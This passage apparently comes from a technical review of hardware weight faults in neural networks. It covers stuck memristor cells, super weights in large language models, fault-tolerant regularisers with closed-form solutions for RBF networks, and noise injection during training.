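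Khan and Sabuj also tested relative errors by giving every cell its own random deviations in two limiting resistances and two switching voltages. The resulting weight errors can be larger than the deviations. For a cell halfway through its range, an upper resistance limit that is 10% too high lowers the weight by about 18%. Accuracy on digits still stayed within 0.11 percentage points of the undamaged network up to a deviation of 25%, and fell from 95.02% to 94.26% at 30%. The network had these deviations throughout training, so the experiment doesn't show how well an already trained network would tolerate them.

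### Storing each layer several times

Storing several copies of each layer protects a trained network against stuck cells without retraining. Yousuf and colleagues tested this in simulation on a network with 784 inputs, 150 hidden units and 10 outputs, trained to recognise handwritten digits with weights of −1, 0 or 1. With 20% of the cells stuck, some high and some low, accuracy was below 40% when the chip stored each layer once. Storing each layer several times at random positions and averaging the copies' output currents raised accuracy above 80%, within 5% of the result without stuck cells.

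Suppose the chip stores a weight of 1 as a fully-on cell minus an off cell, and 20% of cells are stuck, half of them high and half low. The weight then has an 81% chance of staying at 1, an 18% chance of becoming 0 and a 1% chance of becoming −1, which gives a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.42. Averaging six copies reduces the standard deviation to 0.17 but leaves the mean at 0.8. The lower mean does little harm in a classifier.

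Some of the improvement arises because averaging reduces random write errors as well as the effect of stuck cells. The simulated cells had write errors with a standard deviation of 50 µS, half the difference between their lowest and highest conductance. The network needs about 238,000 cells for one copy and 1.43 million for six.

Extra cells helped the spacecraft controller of Rudge and colleagues much less. It used eight cells per weight and had a loss of about 0.07 without faults. When 10% of its cells became stuck at the lowest conductance after training, the loss rose to about 0.34. These losses correspond to angles of about 22 and 49 degrees between the network's commands and the ideal ones. With more faults, the controller performed like an untrained network. Retraining with 10% of the cells stuck reduced the loss to about 0.086.

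Shrinkage of the weights is a likely reason for the difference. If the eight cells contribute equally, each weight keeps 90% of its value on average, as it would with any number of cells. The controller has four layers of weights, so the signal would shrink to $0.9^4$, or 66%, if all its units were linear. Its units are nonlinear, so smaller inputs change the shape of the response as well as its size. Such a distortion often doesn't change a classifier's answer, but a controller has to output accurate numbers.

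### Errors in the smallest weights

The damage also depends on which weights the fault affects. *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues, 2025) applied multiplicative noise to only the smallest 30%, 70% or 90% of a trained network's weights. The networks have 64 hidden units and distinguish either an easy pair of image classes or a hard pair, such as the digits 7 and 9.

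Their noise is much harsher than the usual model. It replaces a weight $w$ with $xw$, where $x$ is a random number between $-a$ and $a$. Since $x$ averages zero, the weight loses its whole value on average, and half the affected weights change sign. The mean squared error is

$$w^2\left(1+\frac{a^2}{3}\right)$$

so even the mildest version does as much damage as an open fault in every affected connection. If the weights are Gaussian, the smallest ones nevertheless contribute little to the total:

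| Affected weights | Their share of the sum of squared weights | Squared weight error at $a=1$, relative to that sum |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest 30% | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Smallest 70% | 22% | 29% |
| Smallest 90% | 56% | 75% |

Accuracy declined as $a$ increased in all three cases, but it fell rapidly only when the noise affected 90% of the weights.

Jankowski and colleagues also tested networks in which they had replaced every weight with its sign (+1 or −1). This makes the small weights as strong as the large ones, which distorts the output. Noise in the smallest 70% of the weights improved the accuracy of these networks on the hard task, probably because the contributions of the small weights tend to cancel when their signs are random. The improvement levelled off as $a$ increased, which makes sense if the noise is applied before the conversion to signs, because it then reverses half the affected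 signs whatever the value of $a$.

### Super weights

A single open fault can ruin a large language model. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the effect of zeroing one weight in the trained model Llama-7B with that of zeroing the 7,000 largest of its other weights.

| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven benchmarks | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
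|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| 7,000 other large weights zeroed | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| One super weight zeroed | 35.1% | 1,211 |

They call such a weight a super weight. Most of the models they examined have no more than three, and Phi-3-mini has the most, with six. A super weight need not be the largest weight in the model, since some of the 7,000 others were larger.

Its importance comes from the signal it multiplies. All the super weights they found are in matrices called down projections, which return the result of a layer's internal calculation to the main stream of signals. Output $j$ of such a matrix is

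$$y_j = \sum_k W_{jk}\,x_k$$

In one early layer, an unusually large weight $W_{jk}$ multiplies an exceptionally large input $x_k$. Their product dominates the sum and creates a huge signal. Skip connections carry this signal through the rest of the model at the same strength, whatever the prompt.

Zeroing the super weight cuts the signal by 75%. The model then assigns far too much probability to common words and punctuation. After the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact Llama-7B predicts "cold" with a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's most likely next word is "the", at 9.0%. The loss of the huge signal explains only part of the damage. When Yu and colleagues zeroed the weight but restored the signal, average accuracy rose only to 50.1%, recovering less than half of the loss.

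The same weights can be located from a single prompt by looking for a layer where both the input and the output of the down projection have a spike. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, checked whether the choice of prompt matters. In the model OLMo-1B, nine positions produced the largest spikes for all 1,000 text samples they tried. They also repeated the zeroing experiment on five models, using the positions that Yu's team had published:

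| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Science questions before | Science questions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.1 | 47,951 | 60.6% | 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.6 | 42,024 | 73.3% | 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.5 | 3,543 | 81.9% | 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.1 | infinite | 80.3% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.4 | infinite | 80.8% | 25.1% |

The multiple-choice questions have four possible answers, so guessing gives about 25%. OLMo-7B kept most of its score although its perplexity rose 4,400-fold. The score depends only on which of the four answers the model gives the highest probability, and a model that can no longer write may still rank them correctly. A fault test that relies on multiple-choice questions can therefore miss a complete failure.

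Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights in the down projections of five other models, including Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-9B. They found no effect and concluded that the phenomenon isn't universal. That conclusion goes further than their evidence, because they chose the weights by size instead of looking for spikes, and size alone doesn't identify a super weight. The experiment does confirm that a language model can lose some of its largest weights without measurable harm.

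### Models with every weight rounded

Rounding changes nearly every weight in a model but does far less harm than zeroing a super weight. Subramanian and colleagues measured a perplexity of 8.92 for an eight-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they used because the 16-bit version didn't fit on their hardware during that test. That is within the range of the intact models in the table above, so the model clearly hadn't collapsed. They didn't measure the same model without rounding, so the exact size of rounding's small effect is unknown.

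NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model, trained mostly in four-bit arithmetic, performed nearly as well as its eight-bit version. Rounding probably sets hundreds of millions of its weights to zero, but these are the smallest weights in their blocks. The model also had rounding errors throughout training, so its performance doesn't show that a model would still work well if it were rounded to four bits only after training.

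Rounding a finished model to a few bits is riskier, partly because of super weights. Subramanian and colleagues found that the super weights of OLMo-1B are on average 58 times as large as their neighbours in the matrix. In an NVFP4 block, a super weight of that relative size would stay almost unchanged, but its 15 neighbours would typically be less than 1/24 as large, so the format would round them to zero.

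Yu and colleagues avoid this by storing the super weight separately at high precision, limiting the size of other unusually large weights, and rounding everything to the nearest available value. They can then use much larger blocks than usual with less loss of quality. Their method protects only a handful of weights, while earlier methods protected hundreds of thousands of sensitive weights in a similar way, which slows down the hardware.

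### Why one open fault can do more harm

Suppose a unit adds up 10,000 ordinary products, each about 0.01 in size with a random sign, and one large product of 100. The ordinary products add up to about 1 in size because the positive and negative ones mostly cancel, so the unit's output is close to 100.

Multiplicative noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ gives each ordinary product an error of about 0.001. Because these errors are independent, their typical total is $0.001 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.1$, compared with 10 if they all had the same sign. Opening one ordinary connection causes an error of 0.01. Opening the connection that produces the large product causes an error of 100 and removes almost the entire output.

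The noise in the large product doesn't cancel, because no other term is big enough to offset it. It changes the output by about 10, or 10%, so the model must tolerate a moderate change in this signal. Experiments by Yu and colleagues suggest that it can. They multiplied super weights by factors between 0 and 3 and found that some amplification slightly improved accuracy.

Coordinated weight changes can do more damage than independent ones. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the super weights of OLMo-1B, accuracy on the science questions fell from 60.65% to about 25%. The weights changed by only 8% on average, less than the 10% noise in the example, but gradient descent chose the changes together, so there was no reason for their effects to cancel. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same matrices raised accuracy to 64.18%, although that comparison comes from a single run.

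Random open faults will rarely hit a super weight. At an open fault rate of one in a million, a chip running Llama-7B has about 7,000 open connections, but the chance that the super weight is among them is also one in a million. Nearly every chip would work well, judging by the small effect of zeroing 7,000 of the largest weights. A simulation of 1,000 random chips would almost certainly not include one with an open fault at the super weight. At a rate of 1%, losing the super weight would be enough to ruin one chip in 100.

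This makes super weights a good target for repeated storage. Storing Llama-7B's super weight six times requires five extra weights, compared with some 35 billion for storing the whole model six times. If the copies fail independently at a rate of 1%, all six are open on one chip in a trillion. Averaging all six copies would give too small a value after one failure, so the chip should use their median or skip any failed copy.

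### Are neural networks inherently fault tolerant?

These experiments show that neural networks are not inherently fault tolerant. A network can spread its information over many weights, but ordinary training doesn't require it to, and Llama-7B depends on a single weight out of billions.

Size does not guarantee tolerance of noise either. Yousuf and colleagues describe larger language models as inherently more robust to analog noise, based on tests of two models with three-valued weights. They varied the precision of the converters between the analog and digital parts of a simulated chip and measured average accuracy on five benchmarks:

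| Converter precision | 830 million parameters | 3.9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 52.7% | 61.8% |
| 12 bits | 52.7% | 61.9% |
| 8 bits | 51.5% | 55.7% |
| 4 bits | 39.1% | 38.9% |

The larger model is more accurate at both 16 and eight bits, but going from 16 to eight lowers its accuracy by 6.1 points, compared with 1.2 for the smaller model. At four bits, both models are at the level of guessing, which is about 40% on this mix of questions. These results suggest the opposite of the claim, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

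How a model divides up its work may matter more. Many recent language models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of many subnetworks. In a small test for the company Ceramic.ai, Wesel zeroed the candidate super weights of four such models (*Language models are getting harder to kill*, 2025). Three could still write coherently, but Qwen3-MoE produced gibberish after losing three weights.

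Wesel suggests that mixture-of-experts models are usually safer because their training penalises heavy reliance on any one expert. Qwen3-MoE applies this penalty over larger batches of text, which lets its experts specialise more. This explanation is plausible but untested. The method could also have missed super weights elsewhere in the other three models, which had large spikes too. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that open models of this type commonly have a very small number of pivotal experts. The three super weights in Qwen3-MoE lie inside experts that the same research had identified as critical, so the damage from losing a whole expert may come largely from one of its weights.

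Tolerance also depends on the task, even with the same architecture. In the experiments of Jankowski and colleagues, networks trained on the easy pair of images tolerated additive weight noise much better than those trained on the hard pair. Replacing every weight with its sign left the easy-task networks fairly accurate but reduced the hard-task ones to chance accuracy. Tolerance can also vary between the layers of a single network. In DistilBERT, a language network that the researchers tested on finding names in text, the earliest layers were the most fragile, while the deeper ones worked just as well with only the signs of their weights.

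## Training a network for known fault rates

Ordinary training ignores faults, so whether the resulting network tolerates them is largely due to chance. A designer who knows the open fault rate and the size of the noise can instead choose the weights that minimise the faulty training error. For an RBF network, this takes little more work than ordinary training, because the faulty training error is still a quadratic function of the weights and can be minimised with a single matrix formula.

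### The regulariser

Let $H$ be the matrix of average products of the hidden units' outputs,

$$H_{jk} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_j(x_i)\,a_k(x_i)$$

and let $\mathrm{diag}(H)$ be the same matrix with everything off the diagonal set to zero. The diagonal entries are the $g_j$ of the earlier formula. The faulty training error then becomes

$$\bar E(w) = \frac{p}{N}\sum_i y_i^2 + (1-p)\bigl[E(w) + w^{\mathsf T}R\,w\bigr], \qquad R = (p+\sigma^2)\,\mathrm{diag}(H) - pH$$

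The first term doesn't depend on the weights, and the factor $1-p$ doesn't move the minimum, so minimising the faulty training error is the same as minimising the ordinary training error plus $w^{\mathsf T}Rw$, which acts as a regulariser. Leung and Sum (2011) identified a regulariser for the two faults together in *Regularizer for Co-existing of Open Weight Fault and Multiplicative Weight Noise*, and Wang and colleagues use it in this form.

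Written out, the regulariser is

$$w^{\mathsf T}Rw = \sigma^2\sum_j g_j w_j^2 \;-\; 2p\sum_{j<k}H_{jk}\,w_j w_k$$

The regulariser for noise penalises each weight separately, while the one for open faults involves only pairs of weights. The outputs of RBF units are positive, so every $H_{jk}$ is positive too. A pair of weights with opposite signs therefore raises the regulariser, and a pair with the same sign lowers it. This makes sense because units whose weights have opposite signs cancel each other, so losing one leaves the other unbalanced.

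In a small example, a network has two hidden units and two training inputs. On the first input, both units output 1 and the target is 1. On the second, they output 0.9 and 1, and the target is 0. Ordinary training finds the output weights 10 and −9, with zero training error. Multiplicative weight noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ raises the mean squared error to 1.72, more than three times the error of a network that always outputs 0. Minimising the expected training error under this noise instead gives the weights 1.45 and −0.87. The error without noise rises from 0 to 0.18, but the error with noise falls from 1.72 to 0.21. Training for a 1% open fault rate gives almost the same weights.

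### The best weights in closed form

Let $h$ be the vector with entries $h_j = \frac1N\sum_i y_i\,a_j(x_i)$. Setting the gradient to zero gives the best weights for each kind of fault:

| Faults | Best weights |
|---|---|
| None | $H^{-1}h$ |
| Multiplicative noise | $\bigl(H + \sigma^2\,\mathrm{diag}(H)\bigr)^{-1}h$ |
| Open faults | $\bigl((1-p)H + p\,\mathrm{diag}(H)\bigr)^{-1}h$ |
| Both | $\bigl((1-p)H + (p+\sigma^2)\,\mathrm{diag}(H)\bigr)^{-1}h$ |

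Sum derived the solutions for noise alone and for open faults alone. Statisticians who study dropout derived the open-fault solution in a different way, as in *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (2024).

The solution for both faults is also equal to

$$\frac{1}{1-p}\left(H + \frac{p+\sigma^2}{1-p}\,\mathrm{diag}(H)\right)^{-1}h$$

Converting open faults into multiplicative noise therefore also works for training. A designer can train the network for the combined variance and then divide the resulting weights by $1-p$.

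Sum's model with at most one dead unit has a similar solution. If one of the $M$ units fails with probability $q$, the best weights are

$$\Bigl(1-\frac qM\Bigr)\left[\Bigl(1-\frac{2q}{M}\Bigr)H + \frac qM\,\mathrm{diag}(H)\right]^{-1}h$$

Sum's paper prints $1-q/M$ where its own objective gives $1-2q/M$. The error has little effect when $q/M$ is small, but for a single unit with $q = 0.1$, the printed formula gives a weight of 0.9 instead of the correct 1.

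### Why there is only one minimum

The term $w^{\mathsf T}Rw$ can be negative. A regulariser normally can't be, because training could then lower it without limit by making the weights larger. With open faults alone, $R$ has a zero diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to zero and at least one is negative unless no two units ever respond to the same input. In the network of ten identical units, ten equal weights $t$ give $w^{\mathsf T}Rw = -9t^2$ at an open fault rate of 10%.

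The whole objective still has a minimum because the ordinary training error grows faster than the regulariser falls. In the ten-unit network it grows as $100t^2$, which leaves $91t^2$. In general, the quadratic part of the objective has the matrix

$$H + R = (1-p)H + (p+\sigma^2)\,\mathrm{diag}(H)$$

The first part is never negative, because $w^{\mathsf T}Hw$ is the mean squared output of the network. The second part is positive for any nonzero weights if there are faults and every unit responds to at least one training input. The objective is therefore strictly convex and has a single minimum.

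Without faults, the lowest point is unique only if $H$ is positive definite, meaning that no nonzero combination of weights gives an output of zero on every training input. Ten identical units fail this condition, so one weight of 1 and ten weights of 0.1 give the same training error. Even a tiny fault rate makes ten equal weights the single best solution.

### The best total weight for identical units

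With $M$ identical units and a target of 1, the best weights are equal and add up to

$$W = \frac{1}{(1-p) + (p+\sigma^2)/M}$$

| Units | Open fault rate | Noise variance | Best total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 10% | 0 | 1 |

Open faults raise the best total weight to compensate for the average shrinkage, while noise lowers it to reduce the scatter. The total exceeds 1 whenever $\sigma^2 < p(M-1)$. With a single unit, open faults don't change the best weight. A chip with an open connection outputs 0 whatever the weight was, so the choice of weight affects only the intact chips, and the best weight for them is 1.

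Spreading the output provides most of the benefit, and adjusting the total adds much less. At an open fault rate of 10%, spreading cuts the mean squared error from 0.1 to 0.019, and raising the total to 1.10 lowers it further, to 0.011. For noise with a variance of 0.1, lowering the total from 1 to 0.99 reduces the error by only 1%.

### Comparison with weight decay

Weight decay is a much older regulariser that designers use mainly to improve results on new data. It adds $\lambda\sum_j w_j^2$ to the training error, with the same constant $\lambda$ for every weight, and its solution is $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}h$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. In many simulations, it also improved fault tolerance. Sum, Luo and colleagues explained why in *Equivalence between Weight Decay Learning and Explicit Regularization to Improve Fault Tolerance* (2008), where they proved that the regulariser for multiplicative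 noise reduces to weight decay under a mild condition.

If every $g_j$ has the same value $g$, the noise penalty $\sigma^2\sum_j g_jw_j^2$ is weight decay with $\lambda = \sigma^2 g$. In the dropout literature, *Ridge Regularization* (2020) likewise shows that randomly removing variables in linear regression acts as weight decay, which statisticians call ridge regression, once the variables have a common scale. In the example with weights of 10 and −9, the $g_j$ are 0.905 and 1, and weight decay with $\lambda = 0.0095$ gives an error within 0.01% of the lowest possible one.

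When the $g_j$ are unequal, a single weight decay coefficient $\lambda$ may not suit every weight. Suppose one unit outputs 1 on 99% of the training inputs, another outputs 1 on the remaining 1%, each outputs 0 otherwise, and the target is always 1. For a noise variance of 0.1, the best weight is 0.91 for both units. Weight decay with $\lambda = 0.099$ gives the first unit this weight but gives the second only 0.09. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the second unit gets the right weight but the first gets 0.999. Weight decay penalises a weight equally however often its unit is active, but a relative error in the weight does more damage when the unit is more active. *Bayesian Dropout* (2015) similarly notes that dropout penalises the weights of large input variables more heavily than ridge regression does.

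For open faults, weight decay also lowers the total weight when it should raise it. In the ten-unit network it gives $W = 1/(1+\lambda/10)$, which is below 1 for every positive $\lambda$, but the best total is 1.10. A $\lambda$ of −0.9 would give that total, but at a saddle point rather than a minimum. Leung and colleagues (2019) therefore state that no setting of the decay parameter gives an optimal fault-tolerant RBF network.

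That objection is weaker if the designer can also rescale the output. Training with weight decay at $\lambda = 0.111$ and then dividing the resulting weights by 0.9 gives exactly the best weights for the ten-unit network. Unequal $g_j$ are harder to correct, but a designer can reduce the problem by rescaling the hidden units' outputs before training.

Anyone who uses weight decay still has to choose the decay parameter $\lambda$. In *On the selection of weight decay parameter for faulty networks*, Leung, Wang and Sum (2010) derived two formulas, one for noise and one for open faults, that predict a faulty network's error from its training error and trained weights. The predictions differed slightly from the true test errors but could be used to locate the best $\lambda$ accurately.

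### Choosing which units to keep

An RBF network with a unit centred on every training input can be needlessly large. Wang and colleagues therefore choose the centres and the weights together. Their simpler method minimises $E(w) + w^{\mathsf T}Rw$ while allowing at most $K$ nonzero weights. It keeps two copies of the weights and repeats three steps:

1. Solve for the first copy with a formula like the closed-form solution, plus a term that pulls it towards the second copy.
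2. Set the second copy to the first plus a correction, then replace everything except the $K$ largest weights with zero.
3. Update the correction according to how far the copies still disagree.

The two copies settled within 100 to 200 rounds in the example Wang and colleagues show. They prove that the procedure converges if the pull is strong enough, but they don't prove that it finds the best set of $K$ units. Their other method replaces the hard limit with a smooth penalty on nonzero weights.

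They compared both methods with six others on six public data sets, setting $p$ and $\sigma^2$ to the same value. The table gives the mean squared test error, averaged over 20 trials, for predicting the age of abalones, a kind of shellfish.

| Method | Trained for faults | No faults | $p=\sigma^2=0.005$ | $p=\sigma^2=0.01$ | $p=\sigma^2=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most $K$ weights | yes | 4.58 | 5.12 | 5.22 | 5.60 |
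| Earlier fault-tolerant least squares | yes | 4.64 | 5.33 | 5.44 | 5.87 |
| Support vector regression | no | 4.75 | 5.39 | 5.55 | 6.28 |
| Homotopy method | no | 4.59 | 51.4 | 56.3 | 62.6 |
| Orthogonal forward regression | no | 5.23 | 580,584 | 1,155,290 | 5,542,897 |

The enormous errors in the last row grow almost exactly in proportion to $(1-p)(p+\sigma^2)$. Nearly all of the error must therefore be scatter from huge weights whose contributions cancel while the network is intact. Support vector regression does well, although it takes no account of faults, because one of its settings limits the size of the weights.

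Fault-aware training can give larger errors than other methods when there are no faults. On the aerofoil noise data, the homotopy method had an error of 0.0067 without faults, compared with 0.0108 for the method with at most $K$ weights. At $p = \sigma^2 = 0.01$, the errors were 0.095 and 0.016, respectively. Removing too many units also worsens performance, as expected from Sum's pruned network. On the abalone data, the fault-tolerant networks had about 150 units at the lowest fault level and about 350 at the highest.

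These test errors come from applying the formula for the average error to the test data, not from damaged hardware. They show how well each method suits the assumed faults, but not whether real chips have them.

### Adding units one at a time

Leung and colleagues' 2019 experiments use extreme learning machines, networks whose hidden units have random, fixed input weights, so that only the output weights need training. An incremental version adds one hidden unit at a time. If $e$ is the vector of remaining errors on the training data, $f$ the vector of current outputs and $a$ the vector of the new unit's outputs, the fault-aware weight of the new unit is

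$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{(e + pf)^{\mathsf T}a}{(1+\sigma^2)\,\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

The term $pf$ is the output that the existing units lose on average, so the new unit is trained to replace it as well as correct the remaining errors.

This rule leaves the older weights unchanged. With identical units and a 10% open fault rate, it gives successive weights of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on. Their total is right, but the first unit has most of the weight, so the ten-unit network has an error of 0.091. A second rule multiplies all the older weights by $1-w_{\text{new}}$ whenever it adds a unit. This gives the ten units equal weights that total 1, and the error falls to 0.019. Both errors are higher than the closed-form solution's 0.011, but neither rule requires solving a large system of equations.

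Leung and colleagues tested the rules on ten regression data sets with 500 hidden units, at three fault levels. Each result is an average over 400 trials, from 20 splits of the data and 20 random sets of hidden units. On the abalone data, with targets scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an open fault rate of 5% and a noise variance of 0.09 gave these test errors:

| Training method | Mean squared error |
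|---|---|
| All weights at once, ignoring faults | 0.651 |
| One unit at a time, older weights fixed, ignoring faults | 0.0229 |
| One unit at a time, older weights rescaled, ignoring faults | 0.163 |
| One unit at a time, older weights fixed, fault-aware | 0.0206 |
| One unit at a time, older weights rescaled, fault-aware | 0.0085 |

The first network would do better if it ignored its input and always output 0.5, which would limit its error to 0.25. Under ordinary theory it is still the preferred choice, because it has the lowest training error without faults. Rescaling the older weights helps only when the rule accounts for faults. Otherwise it produces many large weights, which the researchers think cause the poor fault tolerance.

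### When the assumed fault rates are wrong

A designer rarely knows the fault rates exactly. In another experiment on the abalone data, Leung and colleagues kept the true rates at $p = 0.05$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.09$ but trained the networks for three different fault levels:

| Rates assumed in training | Error, older weights fixed | Error, older weights rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| $p = 0.01$, $\sigma^2 = 0.04$ | 0.0217 | 0.0081 |
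| $p = 0.05$, $\sigma^2 = 0.09$ (true) | 0.0205 | 0.0075 |
| $p = 0.1$, $\sigma^2 = 0.16$ | 0.0196 | 0.0078 |
| Faults ignored | 0.0229 | 0.179 |

Training for roughly the right fault rate was far better than ignoring faults. With rescaling, assuming too few faults raised the error by 8% and assuming too many raised it by 4%. The rule with fixed older weights worked best when the assumed fault rate was too high. This rule never changes its early weights, so its result isn't the true minimum for any fault rate, and assuming too many faults probably helps by keeping those early weights smaller.

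Training for faults that never occurred raised the error only slightly. On intact networks, the rule with fixed older weights had an error of 0.00822 when it assumed the middle fault level and 0.00798 when it ignored faults. Ho, Leung and Sum (2011), in *Training RBF network to tolerate single node fault*, also found that a wrong tuning parameter made no significant difference to performance.

A pessimistic guess isn't always safe, though. In the network with ten identical units, suppose the true open fault rate $p$ is 10% but the designer assumes 20%. The total weight is then 1.22 and the mean squared error is 0.023, worse than the 0.019 from equal weights that sum to 1, because the designer has compensated for more shrinkage than occurs. Overestimating the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is less dangerous. For the two units with weights of 10 and −9, training for ten times the true variance of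 0.01 gives an error of 0.23, close to the best possible 0.21, while training for a tenth of it gives 0.62. If both $p$ and $\sigma^2$ are uncertain, overstating $\sigma^2$ is probably wiser than overstating $p$.

The exact distribution of the faults matters less than their size. *Machine Learning's Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal* (2020) proves that, in linear regression, dropout gives the best weights for the worst case when the random factors may follow any distribution in a certain set. In the worst distribution, each factor is 0 with probability $\delta$ and $1/(1-\delta)$ otherwise. This distribution has the largest variance possible for independent factors that average 1 and stay between these two values. After the correction for shrinkage, training for open faults therefore also gives a guarantee against milder faults whose distribution is unknown.

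LeJeune and colleagues also allow the fault rate to differ between connections. If connection $j$ is open with probability $p_j$, the designer trains with a penalty of $\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}\,g_jw_j^2$ on each weight and, after training, divides the weight by $1-p_j$. The penalty is stronger for less reliable connections.

### New data and outliers

The regulariser minimises the error on the training data, but users care about the error on new data. The thesis *Regularizer design for fault tolerant neural networks* (2011) raises this objection to existing regularisers for dead units and gives a formula that predicts the error of faulty networks on new data.

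A standard argument shows what such a formula has to contain. Suppose each target is a true value plus an independent random error of variance $S$. For the closed-form weights, the average faulty error on fresh targets for the same inputs exceeds the faulty training error by

$$\frac{2S}{N}\,(1-p)\,\mathrm{tr}\Bigl[\bigl((1-p)H + (p+\sigma^2)\,\mathrm{diag}(H)\bigr)^{-1}H\Bigr]$$

where $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. Everything after $2S/N$ acts as an effective number of weights. Without faults it equals $M$, if $H$ is positive definite. For the ten identical units at an open fault rate of 10% it is 0.99, so they overfit no more than a single weight would.

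Leung and Sum used their 2012 formula for open and multiplicative weight faults to set the regulariser's strength and the width of the RBF units. In 2017, Leung and colleagues combined a training objective for both faults with a similar formula, which they also used to choose the width.

Badly wrong training targets cause a different problem, because squaring the errors gives these outliers a great deal of influence, which the fault regulariser doesn't reduce. The correntropy criterion replaces the squared error $e^2$ of each example with $1-\exp(-e^2/2s^2)$, which levels off for large errors. In practice, training repeatedly solves a least-squares problem in which each example counts in proportion to $\exp(-e^2/2s^2)$. With $s = 0.2$, an example with an error of 0.1 counts at 88% of full strength, and one with an error of 1 counts for almost nothing.

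Robustness to outliers doesn't by itself make a network fault tolerant. *A Fault Aware Broad Learning System for Concurrent Network Failure Situations* (2021) adds a fault regulariser to broad learning systems, which are wide, flat networks with two groups of hidden units. The regularised system outperformed the classical version and a version based on correntropy under weight and unit failures. To combine the two ideas, a designer can use the average squared error under faults as $e^2$, compute $H$ and $h$ as weighted averages over the examples, and apply the closed-form solution in every round.

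### Networks with several layers

The closed-form solution requires the output to be linear in the faulty weights. For multilayer networks, *Fault Tolerant Regularizers for Multilayer Feedforward Networks* (Qiao, Leung and Sum, 2009) uses slopes to approximate the effect of open weights, so that the objective again splits into the training error and a simple regulariser. *Regularizers for fault tolerant multilayer feedforward networks* (Mak, Sum and Leung, 2011) does this for both open weights and dead units. Backpropagation, the usual way to compute gradients in multilayer networks, can minimise these objectives without simulating many faulty networks.

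To first order, the scatter from open faults follows Choi and Choi's formula for multiplicative noise, with $p(1-p)$ in place of $\sigma^2$. But an open fault is a large change, so an estimate based on the slope can be badly wrong. Suppose a tanh unit has one input of 1 with a weight of 5. Its output is 0.9999. Based on the slope, opening the connection should lower the output by 0.0009, but it actually falls to 0. A penalty based on slopes could even make matters worse, since training can reduce it by pushing units into the flat part of their response without making the network more tolerant of open faults.

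### Scale and shared faults

The networks in these experiments are tiny by current standards, with at most about 1,500 hidden units, and the theory assumes that only the output weights are faulty. Solving the equations takes time proportional to $M^3$. With a million units, $H$ would have a trillion entries and take up eight terabytes at the usual eight bytes per number. In their 2017 paper, Leung and colleagues partly address this with an online algorithm, which updates the weights as it processes individual examples, and give conditions under which it converges. They caution in their 2019 paper that their algorithms minimise squared error and may not suit classification tasks, where the share of wrong answers matters.

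Independence of the faults is easier to give up. If the random factors on weights $j$ and $k$ have the covariance $C_{jk}$, the best weights are

$$w = (1-p)\bigl[(1-p)^2H + C\circ H\bigr]^{-1}h$$

where $C\circ H$ is the matrix with entries $C_{jk}H_{jk}$. The designer only has to know the covariances.

A uniform correlation hardly changes the best weights in the ten-unit network. With a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of switches and an open fault rate of 10%, the best total weight is 1.09 instead of 1.10, although the lowest possible error nearly doubles, from 0.011 to 0.021. An uneven correlation can change the weights substantially. If nine of the ten units share a wire that breaks with probability 0.1, and the tenth has its own wire with the same risk, training for independent faults gives every unit a weight of 0.11 and an error of 0.089. The best solution gives the tenth unit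 a weight of 0.53, as much as the other nine together, and reduces the error to 0.053.

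## Weight faults that are present during training

The closed-form solution uses only the fault rates, so training involves no actual faults. Faults are present in two other situations. In noise injection, a designer deliberately disturbs the weights at every training step to prepare the network for later noise. A network may also be trained on the imperfect chip that will later run it, where the faults can't be switched off. The usual way of injecting multiplicative noise omits a factor of $1+b$, where $b$ is the relative error in the weight. A computer can restore this factor during noise injection because it stores the exact weight $w$ and the value of $b$ it has just drawn. This correction isn't possible on the chip, where only the faulty weight is available.

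### The first injection experiments

Murray and Edwards proposed noise injection in 1992 with analog chips in mind. At each step they multiplied every weight by $1+b$, with a new $b$ for each weight, and trained a multilayer network on the resulting error. To predict the effect, they expanded the network's output $f$ to second order in the noise. For a squared error $(y-f)^2$, the noise adds on average

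$$\sigma^2\sum_i w_i^2\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}\right)^2 - (y-f)\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial w_i^2}\right]$$

The first term is the output variance that Choi and Choi derived. It is large when the output depends heavily on a few large weights, so reducing it should spread that dependence over more weights. Reducing it also favours hidden units that are firmly on or off, because the output of an S-shaped unit barely changes with its weights there. The second term contains the remaining error $y-f$, so it matters mostly early in training. It can be negative, and Murray and Edwards argued that it moves the weights towards promising regions and speeds up learning.

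They tested these predictions on two tasks, finding eyes in 16-by-16-pixel sections of face images and recognising the 26 letters from 25 binary pixels. The noise was uniform, with limits of up to ±40% (a $\sigma$ of 23%), and they lowered it gradually to 1% as training converged. They trained 35 networks at each noise level.

Accuracy on new face images rose from 67.9% without noise to 75.4% at the highest noise level. Murray and Edwards also removed up to a quarter of the weights at random after training. Networks trained with multiplicative noise lost accuracy more slowly under these open faults on both tasks, although this was measured only on the training data. In the letter task, noise of up to about 30% also shortened training, but higher levels made it chaotic.

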